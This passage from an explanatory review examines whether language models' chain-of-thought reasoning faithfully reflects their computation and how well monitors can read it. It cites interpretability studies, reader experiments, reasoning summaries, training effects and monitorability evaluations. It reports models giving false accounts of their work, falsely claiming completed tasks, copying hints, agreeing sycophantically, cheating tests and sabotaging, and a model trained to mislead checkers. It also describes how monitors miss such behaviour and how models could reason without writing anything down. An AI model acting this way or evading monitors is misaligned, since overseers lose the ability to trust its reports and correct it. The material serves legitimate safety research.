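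The paper also examines moments when a model reconsiders, backtracks or has a sudden realisation. According to the abstract, these occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifts a lot. The counts show a smaller difference than this wording suggests. In R1's MMLU chains, such moments made up 4.5% of steps in ordinary responses and 2.0% in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. They also did not reliably occur close to a shift in the probe's reading. A "wait" in the text is therefore only weak evidence that the model is uncertain.

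### How a model adds 36 and 59

A probe can show that an answer is present, but not how the model computed it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", components that often respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features influenced which others, then suppressed some in the real model to check whether its output changed as expected.

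When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 95, which is the method taught in school. The part about the last digits is roughly right, but the researchers found that the model had made an estimate instead of carrying the 1.

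Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why a model's explanation of its arithmetic differs from the method it uses. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but nobody shows it how to add inside its network, so it develops its own method. The explanation and the method don't need to agree, and the model has no obvious way to check whether they do.

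The model gave this explanation after answering in one word, so it does not show that written reasoning is false. Lindsey and colleagues also traced three chains of thought. In one, the model was asked for the square root of 0.64 and internally computed the square root of 64, as it had written. In another, it was asked for the cosine of 23,423. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation.

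In the third, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested result, the chain changed to match it. Altering the 0.8 might well have changed the final answer, since the next step multiplied it by 5. The chain could therefore pass a test of whether the model uses it and still be wrong about where the number came from.

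These few selected cases from one model are good evidence that such mismatches exist, but they don't show how common the mismatches are. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of the computation.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

Korbak and colleagues give a reason to expect a model to depend on its chain of thought when a problem is hard enough. They base their argument on the structure of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models.

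A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what lower layers computed for the current token and earlier ones. Information from a higher layer can get back to a lower one only through the text, when the model writes a token and then takes it as input to compute the next.

Suppose a model has 60 layers, and a problem takes 600 operations, each depending on the one before. Even if every layer performs one operation, the model can do only 60 in a row before it reaches the last layer. To continue, it has to write down something that carries the result so far. This is why Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as working memory.

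The same structure limits what filler can do. A row of dots gives the model more places to compute in parallel. But the dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom.

Boppana and colleagues' results fit this argument. The answer was available at the start for questions that mostly require recall, but emerged gradually for questions that take several steps. The results on addition problems also fit, since models relied more on their chains as the problems got harder.

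We can't tell from the argument how hard a problem has to be before a model needs to write out its reasoning. Models can do some multi-step reasoning without writing. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin" immediately, and they found that it had internally gone from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento". Korbak and colleagues expect that fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models become able to do more of it internally.

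The argument also leaves open whether the text is complete. It guarantees only that some of the information needed for a long computation goes through the chain of thought. The text can still omit an influence that takes no working out, such as the preference for male applicants in the hiring example.

The Transformer architecture also doesn't guarantee that the words in a chain of thought mean what they seem to mean. In principle, a model could use ordinary sentences as a code. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly use words as people do, because they learned from human writing. Lanham and colleagues' paraphrase test supports this for one model from 2023, but it would not detect a code that survives rewording, such as one based on the order in which the chain mentions the options.

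### Why an unused step can still be true

If removing a step leaves the answer unchanged, the model could reach the answer without that piece of text. The step may still reflect the model's reasoning. The model may have followed the same reasoning internally and then written it down, or the rest of the chain may have contained the same information.

Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote, "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin," before it answered the question about Dallas. Deleting the sentence would probably not change the answer, because the model answers correctly without it. The sentence would therefore be decorative by the tests of necessity and truncation. Yet it would accurately describe the two steps that Lindsey and colleagues found inside the model.

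The model wrote its explanation of 36 plus 59 after the answer, so the answer did not depend on that explanation either. But the explanation described carrying the 1, which is not how the model computed the sum. A test that only alters the text could not distinguish these two cases. Lindsey and colleagues could because they had traced the computation, which took a few hours of human work even for prompts of a few dozen words.

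## What readers conclude from a model's reasoning

Most readers can't trace a model's computation, so they rely on the text alone to judge how the model reached its answer, whether the answer is right and whether to act on it. They can misread even a faithful chain of thought and draw the wrong conclusions.

### Guessing which steps mattered

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influenced later ones. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solve 15 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Then they picked a target sentence in the chain, deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the target again. The model always chose the most probable token, so random variation could not cause a change. Another model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0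 to 10. The researchers counted the deleted sentence as an influence on the target if the rating was 2 or less, and as having no influence if it was 8 or more.

The researchers turned these results into multiple-choice questions. Readers saw the problem, the chain up to the target and four marked sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, they also saw how the target would have begun without that sentence.

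Eighty native English speakers with university degrees each answered 50 questions. They were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and the best reader scored 48%. Readers who took longer or had a scientific background did no better. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the readers chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only 40% of the time.

In the paper's sample question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice among the marked sentences is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Many readers would probably instead choose the marked sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

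A reader who chose the restatement would be wrong about what made the model write that sentence at that point, but might still understand where the 60 metres came from. Deleting the restatement changes nothing because the problem contains the same number. The sentence just before the target may often matter most, but the test leaves it out because the model would write it again if the researchers deleted it.

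Levy and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that readers can't tell which sentences influence a chain of thought, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand its argument. It would also help to know how well people do on the same test with reasoning written by a person. Scores depended heavily on the model: readers scored 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen-3. The Qwen-3 score is below chance, which suggests that something about those questions drew readers to the wrong sentences. With about 25 questions per model, a few such questions could change the score a lot.

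Readers also disagree with one another. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people which step of a written solution led most directly to the answer. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the solution's format. Some of this disagreement may be reasonable, since a solution can have several important steps, but two people can still read the same chain and reach different accounts of how it led to the answer.

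### Using an explanation to answer the question yourself

A reader may not care how the model works and may only want help with the question. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested this with explanations from GPT-3 and two versions of T5. Five crowdworkers answered each question, saw a model's explanation and answered again. The researchers took the majority answer each time and sorted the explanations into three groups:

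- useful, if people were wrong before and right afterwards
- not useful, if people were wrong afterwards
- unsure, if people were right both times

| Questions | Explanations from | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | GPT-3 | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% |
| StrategyQA | T5-Large | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% |
| OpenBookQA | GPT-3 | 16.1% | 54.2% | 29.7% |
| OpenBookQA | T5-Large | 14.9% | 59.8% | 25.3% |

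Joshi and colleagues call these results far from satisfactory, but the low share of useful explanations partly reflects how much people already knew. In more than half of the StrategyQA cases with GPT-3, people were right from the start, so there was no mistake for the explanation to correct. When they started wrong, they corrected themselves at least 44% of the time. That rate isn't necessarily impressive, because changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always makes it right. A control group that answered twice without seeing an explanation would have shown how often people change their minds anyway.

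T5-Large answered 67.0% of the StrategyQA questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 60.0%, but GPT-3's explanations were useful more often and left people with the wrong answer much less often.

Joshi and colleagues then tested whether people could apply an explanation to new questions. Some were rephrasings of the original question, some were altered so that the answer flipped, and others needed similar reasoning. For example, one explanation was that the Moscow Kremlin covers 68 acres and Disneyland 85, so the Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland. The flipped question was whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. People answered each new question before and after seeing the explanation of the original one.

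Useful explanations raised people's accuracy on the new questions, while ones that were not useful often lowered it. The evidence that people learned something general is weaker. For example, one original question is whether fruits rich in vitamin C can be bad for health, and its explanation is that oranges can wear down tooth enamel. The "similar reasoning" question is whether oranges can be bad for health, which the explanation has already answered.

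This test compares people's answers with the truth, whereas a prediction test compares them with the model's other answers. A faithful explanation of a mistake therefore helps people predict the model but makes their own answers less accurate. Suppose a model says that a tomato is not botanically a fruit because fruits are sweet. A reader could correctly predict that the model will say the same of a cucumber, but would get the cucumber question wrong by relying on the explanation, since a cucumber is also botanically a fruit.

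An unsound explanation can also lead people to the right answer. Joshi and colleagues classed one such explanation as useful. It addressed whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, and said that the movement began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. The movement really began in the early twentieth century, but the false date still leads to the correct answer, "yes".

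### Confidence, accuracy and reliance

An explanation can affect how confident readers are in an answer, how often they judge it correctly and whether they act on it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, an observable behavior. The researchers had 77 people work on three tasks with a chatbot whose replies contained planted misinformation, and measured how much of the misinformation influenced their final answers. People who relied too much on the chatbot kept going back to its replies. Those who didn't tended to read the task carefully first, check the reply and then work more independently.

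Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In this invented example, three groups judge the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong.

| Group | Average confidence in the answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65% | 56 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 66 |
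| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 76 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 78 |
| Informative explanation | 75% | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation raises readers' confidence, and it raises their accuracy only because the model is usually right. Readers who see it accept nearly every answer, including 18 of the 20 wrong ones. If only half of the answers were right and readers still accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates, the persuasive explanation would lower accuracy from 60% to about 53%. Measuring only confidence, or only accuracy with a good model, therefore doesn't show whether an explanation helps readers judge answers or just makes them more likely to accept any answer.

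Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found an effect much like persuasion. Their 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones:

AUC = share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer got the higher estimate

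With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The models' probabilities, which people couldn't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore had information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short version 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

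People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and least confident when they saw no reasons. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, which is no real difference. Both scores were probably low partly because the researchers assigned the "sure" and "not sure" wording without regard to whether the model was likely to be right.

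When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's probability, people's estimates became more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. So people can make good use of expressions of doubt when they are accurate. The researchers reanalyzed existing responses and chose cut-offs to fit the data, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller in a product.

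### Catching wrong answers

The models in that experiment gave ordinary explanations, not the long chains of a reasoning model. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compared several kinds of text, including the full reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The participants were high school graduates, in groups of 25. The questions came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, so most participants could follow the subject but not solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

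| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

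The table does not support the abstract's claims that reasoning traces made people accept answers "regardless of their correctness" and that only the two-sided arguments improved their ability to tell right from wrong. R1's full reasoning made people accept more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones, and it produced the largest difference between the two. People accepted the smallest share of wrong answers after seeing two-sided arguments. But each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so even the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% could easily be chance.

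None of the texts protected readers much, since they still accepted around half of the wrong answers. This matters most for users who ask a model because they can't solve the problem themselves.

Participants also said whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of R1's reasoning, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the explanations after R1 answered.

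People judged 66.7% of R1's answers correctly when they rated its reasoning as unhelpful, compared with 55.8% when they rated it as helpful. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful reasoning were wrong, so confusion was a sensible reason to doubt them, and people accepted only 35.6% of these answers.

Lim and colleagues tested whether the format of the reasoning affects how well people find mistakes. They had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats, planted a single error in some of the solutions and asked people to find the faulty step. Four of the formats were:

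| Format | Preferred overall | Faulty step found | False alarm on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by the solution, was one of the worst for finding errors. It is less clear that the formats differ in false alarms. Each person judged each format only once in this task, so the false alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% might be 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24. People also saw all six versions of the same problem and could have found some errors by comparing them. Readers normally see only one version, so 95.5% is probably too optimistic.

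### Summaries in place of the reasoning

Users of the leading closed models see at most a summary of the chain of thought, according to the developers' own documentation. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw chain. A different model writes the summary, and newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return it only if the developer requests it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its current models and provides a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.5, describes the same arrangement and warns that the summary may be empty, for example when the model did little reasoning.

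Anthropic says it summarizes its models' reasoning to prevent misuse, while OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety. When Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries, some developers who had used the raw reasoning to find faults objected. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind called the change "purely cosmetic" and said that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app.

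A summary is usually easier to read than a chain of thousands of tokens, but it may not reflect the chain, which itself may not reflect the model's computation. Suppose a professor's hint changes a model's answer in 100 cases. The hint appears in 60 of the chains, and in the summaries of 45 of those. A user who reads only the summaries sees no mention of the hint in 55 cases, and can't tell the 40 where the model left it out from the 15 where the summariser dropped it. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a passing remark about a hint might not count as one.

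Summaries also remove some of the evidence readers could use. A summary may leave out the confusion that made people rightly suspicious of R1's answers, or the point where a calculation went wrong, and it could make the reasoning sound more orderly than it was.

Outsiders also can't test a summary the way they would test a chain of thought. According to Anthropic, the model that does the reasoning never receives the summary, so the summary can't have influenced the answer, and editing it would reveal nothing. Researchers outside the company need the raw text, which they can get from open-weight models. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI tells companies that host its open-weight models to return the raw chain by default, though its own hosted models don't offer this.

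OpenAI's guide includes a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary says that Paris is known for its history, art and culture, and that it might be nice to add a hint of that charm, but it ends with the choice of a direct answer. The answer itself is just that the capital of France is Paris. A reader can't tell from the summary alone whether the idea of adding charm came from the model that answered or the one that summarised.

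## How training changes what the written reasoning shows

Training shapes even the raw chain of thought. Reinforcement learning makes chains more or less likely, mostly according to the answers they lead to. It can improve the answers without making the reasoning easier to read or a more accurate account of how the model reached them.

### Rewarding only the answer

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a program that checked the final answer and the format. Suppose a model trained this way solves a problem twice, once writing out every step in plain English and once writing only a few fragments in two languages before the answer. Both attempts get the same reward, so training does not favor the readable one.

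Training can also reward a shortcut nearly as much as solving the problem. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learns arithmetic from problems that come with hints, 75% of them correct. A model that always copies the hint gets 75% of the answers right. If it could solve only 60% of the problems itself, it would score higher by copying, regardless of what it wrote in its chain of thought about adding and carrying. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy levelled off near 75%. Accuracy alone can't show whether a model is calculating or copying, so the study also measured how often the model followed wrong hints.

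*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, lists several ways in which training could make a chain less informative. If the developer limits the length of the reasoning, the model has an incentive to use something more compact than ordinary language. Grading the style of the final answer can also affect the style of the chain, because the same weights produce both. Random noise in training updates could slowly change how the model uses words. But if nobody grades the chain, training may make the model mention something more often when doing so helps it reach a rewarded answer.

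### Rewarding how the reasoning looks

A developer who finds something objectionable in a model's chain of thought may want to penalize the chain itself. For example, a model that screens job applicants might prefer men when the decision is close and sometimes say so in its reasoning. If the developer lowers the reward whenever the chain mentions gender, the model can avoid the penalty by dropping the preference or by no longer mentioning it. If it only stops mentioning gender, its decisions stay the same and the developer loses the evidence of the preference.

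*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) reports that several earlier studies found that rewarding a chain for satisfying a monitor can make it a worse guide to the model's behaviour. A reward on the text is less risky when the text it favours also helps with the task. If a model has to keep track of 20 coin flips, a reward for writing down the result after each flip would probably make the chain more informative and the answer more accurate.

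### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve school mathematics problems in a way that is easy to check. When they trained a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

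Their alternative used a small model as a checker and a larger one to write the solutions. The larger model earned its reward for correct solutions that the checker accepted when in the "helpful" role, and for wrong ones that it accepted when in the "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the checker on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. Without the sneaky role, the checker would not have learned to resist wrong solutions that look right.

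As training went on, the checker became harder to fool, and people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. They also became less accurate at judging the sneaky ones, so the same procedure produced a model better at misleading people. The helpful model ended up less accurate than one trained only for correct answers, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

This method changes the model that writes the explanations, whereas the filter that Wiegreffe and colleagues used only chose among explanations GPT-3 had already written. But the method rewards solutions for being checkable, and a checkable solution may not be faithful. A model could find the answer one way and write a clean proof another way, and the checker would still accept the proof. This may not matter for a mathematics problem, because a valid proof establishes the answer however the model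 found it. But a decision about a job applicant has no proof to check, so a reader needs to know the actual reason for it.

### Conflicting results on checkable rewards

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether training with automatically checkable rewards makes reasoning more faithful. Xiong and colleagues trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion weights, and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. They planted hints in test questions and had another model read the chains to detect whether a hint had influenced the answer. They scored this detection from 0 to 1, with higher scores for catching more influenced answers and raising fewer false alarms.

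| Training data | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Everything except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and it depended on the training data. Training on precise instructions, such as a required format, helped most at first. When Xiong and colleagues added 600 steps of this training to the larger model, which had not had any, its peak score was 0.639, compared with 0.542 without it. The model with the added steps also trained for longer in total, which may account for part of the difference.

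The early gains are probably somewhat overstated. Each is the best result from the first 300 steps minus the result before training, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to be a lucky one. But this wouldn't explain why some kinds of training data did much better than others.

Better task performance did not reliably come with better scores. For the larger model, mathematical ability and the score for mathematics moved in opposite directions. Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depend more on the reasoning. This makes sense because a model that attends more to the prompt may mention the hint it contains more often, which makes the hint easier for a monitor to find even if the answer relies on the chain no more than before.

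Basu and Chakraborty reach a more favourable conclusion about reinforcement learning. When they removed one reasoning step at a time, the answers of o4-mini and two DeepSeek-R1 models depended on individual steps far more than those of most other models. They attribute this to reinforcement learning. But the two DeepSeek models are distilled versions, which DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's output without any reinforcement learning of their own. Basu and Chakraborty also put Grok 4's reasoning mode in the group without reinforcement learning, but note that xAI has not said how it trained the model and that they classified it by its behaviour. If models are grouped by their results, the difference between the groups can't show what caused those results.

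The same paper cites an experiment by Han, Lee and Do in which training with checkable rewards lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise argues that rewarding a model for right answers doesn't make those answers depend on its reasoning.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found something similar in models that answer questions about images. As training raised accuracy, the share of responses whose chain was correct and agreed with the answer tended to lag behind accuracy. This measure would penalize a chain that accurately showed how the model made a mistake, which is the problem Jacovi and Goldberg saw in using gold labels to judge faithfulness. It does detect answers that contradict the reasoning before them.

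The studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A model can learn to mention hints more often while its answers become less dependent on its written steps. Xiong and colleagues would report an improvement in that case, while Basu and Chakraborty's test would show a decline. On current evidence, training with checkable rewards has no consistent effect on faithfulness, and the training data matter at least as much as the method.

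### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI published a broader set of tests, with 13 evaluations in 24 settings. Guan and colleagues designed them to measure monitorability, which they define as how accurately a monitor can predict a particular property of a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model being monitored, so a perfectly faithful chain of thought in French would have low monitorability if the monitor couldn't interpret French.

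A chain can also be monitorable without being fully faithful. If it shows that a model is about to delete a test file, the monitor can raise an alarm even if the stated reason for the deletion is wrong.

Guan and colleagues used three kinds of test:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the input and ask whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer. In one, a model diagnoses a patient with and without the patient's own opinion. In another, the model has stored information about a user, such as their gender, which may change its advice about money or fitness.
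- **Process tests** use problems with only a few known solutions. In one, a muon, a short-lived particle, travels 1,000 metres before it decays, and the model has to work out its speed from its average lifetime. Experts listed three valid routes to the answer, and the monitor looks for any of them in the chains that got it right.
- **Outcome-property tests** check whether the monitor can detect something that the result reveals. If a model passes the tests for an impossible programming task, for example, it must have cheated.

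The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 runs with cheating and clears 90 of 100 honest runs. Its score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Flipping a coin would give 0.25, and flagging every run would give 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because if only 10 runs in 1,000 involved cheating, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate but score 0.

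The score also allows a fair comparison between a model that cheats often and one that cheats rarely, because it doesn't depend on how common cheating is. For the same reason, it doesn't show what share of alarms would be false in practice. As with METR's detector, most alarms could be false if cheating is rare, even when both rates are high.

Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model may give the hinted answer without using the hint. Guan and colleagues work through a case with four options. Without a hint, the model guesses and picks a given option 25% of the time. With a hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it gives the hinted answer in 80% + 20% × 25% = 85% of cases. The hint is really responsible for 80 of every 85 hinted answers, or 94%. But an experimenter sees only the 25% and the 85%, and from these can be sure of only

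(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 = 71%

The monitor therefore gets full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least 71% of the hinted answers. If it flags 60%, it gets 0.60 / 0.71, or about 0.85. This scoring avoids penalising the monitor for missing answers that the hint may not have caused, but it is lenient, since a monitor in this example could miss up to 29% of the hinted answers and still get full marks.

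Process tests measure only how often the monitor finds a valid route. They have no reliable negative cases, because a model that answers wrongly may have used a valid method and made an arithmetic mistake. The true negative rate is therefore set to 1, which means a monitor that always output "yes" would score perfectly. Guan and colleagues wrote some negative examples by hand to check that their monitors did not do this.

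### Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes most leading reasoning models as fairly but not perfectly monitorable. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answer. With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, monitorability scores generally rose when models reasoned for longer.

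The result on length can be reconciled with Anthropic's earlier finding that chains which left out a hint were longer than those that mentioned it. OpenAI mostly compared the same model at different levels of reasoning effort, whereas Anthropic compared chains written for different questions. A hard question may both lengthen the chain and make the model less likely to mention a hint. Xiong and colleagues also found lower scores on harder tasks.

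The high scores had clear exceptions. Models often agreed with users' judgements of personal conflicts, and monitors had great difficulty detecting this from the chains. Monitors also missed some cases where the model's tools had failed and it falsely told the user it had finished the job. A false claim like this takes no planning, so the chain need not contain any sign of it.

The comparison between developers is less certain. OpenAI's models mostly scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model, but every monitor was also an OpenAI model. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that chains may be easier for a monitor to interpret when they come from models with a similar writing style.

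Guan and colleagues also followed the large reinforcement learning runs for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose at the start of both and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable drop in the middle of the Codex run. It mostly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability at that scale, but stressed that two runs are not much evidence.

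To study model size, OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, spanned a 100-fold range of computation. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a large model that reasoned briefly, and its chain of thought was easier to monitor. But using the small model this way takes more computation, and it may perform slightly worse than the large model would with the same computation. OpenAI calls this a monitorability tax. The exact size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of the middle sizes did not fit the trend.

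### Communication or misbehaviour

One published criticism of these tests is that only the outcome-property ones measure how well a monitor detects bad behaviour. Intervention tests measure whether a model reports what influenced its answer, and process tests measure whether it writes down its method. A model could score very well on both and still leave no sign in its chain of thought when it sabotages software.

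Guan and colleagues expect the neutral tests to be informative about misbehaviour, and found some support for this in the correlations between their evaluations. They also argue for keeping such tests because, as models become better behaved, there will be fewer cases of misbehaviour to detect, and a test with almost no positive cases can't measure much. But, as OpenAI says, it is still an open question how well results on neutral tasks carry over to real misbehaviour.

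With the outcome-property tests, the difficulty is knowing for certain what the model did. Passing an impossible task proves cheating only if the task really is impossible, and critics who rebuilt some of the programming tasks found that models could solve a few of them without cheating. Guan and colleagues had similar problems with sabotage. Monitors often flagged failed attempts, and the test counted these flags as false alarms because the sabotage had not succeeded.

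With *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets, along with a new way to filter out cases where random variation hides the effect of an intervention. The filter addresses the noise, but not the question of what the intervention tests measure.

### How things stood in late 2026

OpenAI's tone changed within a year. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that the model performed better than its predecessors but was harder to monitor. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

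The November study based this on two indirect measures rather than on monitorability scores: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what its chain of thought looks like.

The first is closely related to pretraining. A standard measure of how well a model has learned to predict text is its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives a probability of 1/8 to every token that actually comes next has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without a written chain. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2026), draganover collected further evidence of this relationship and called on all the leading developers to publish their figures.

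If this holds, developers face an awkward trade-off, because lower perplexity is one of their main goals in pretraining. To avoid it, they would have to accept weaker models or find another way to monitor strong ones.

Some changes in architecture had a similar effect in OpenAI's study. draganover cites a news report that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes each token through the same layers more than once. Looping weakens the argument that long reasoning has to go through the text. If the 60-layer model in the earlier example went through its layers four times, it could do 240 operations before it had to write anything down, and a problem of 600 operations would take three such stretches instead of ten.

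The second measure, controllability, is how well a model follows instructions about the form or content of its chain. A model that can't control its chain is presumably also bad at concealing its reasoning on purpose. In March 2026, OpenAI had found that controllability was surprisingly low and that it fell quickly with more training after pretraining and with longer reasoning. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. The two findings could both be true, since different kinds of training may have different effects, but the November result makes the March one less reassuring.

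OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still do so, as Claude 3.5 Haiku could have done when naming the capital of Texas. The measures therefore show that models have less need to reveal their reasoning, but not that they reveal less of it.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how well models reason without a written chain of thought by how long a person would need for the same task. It estimates about three minutes for current models and describes the growth in this time as exponential. If the trend continues, models could reach 25 minutes by 2030. Three minutes might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. Redwood Research thinks it is probably not enough for complicated long-term plans. The estimate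 may be too low, because better prompts or different questions could bring out more ability.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, reported similar trends on 2 December 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. One sign is that newer models solve harder problems without written steps.

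Such results may partly reflect contamination, meaning that the test problems, or very similar ones, were in the training data. A model that remembers an answer doesn't need to reason, in writing or otherwise. Contamination would make the growth in unwritten reasoning look faster than it is, particularly for newer models trained on more recent text. Testing models on new problems, or on old ones with changed numbers, would help separate memory from reasoning.

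### Asking a model to examine its own reasoning

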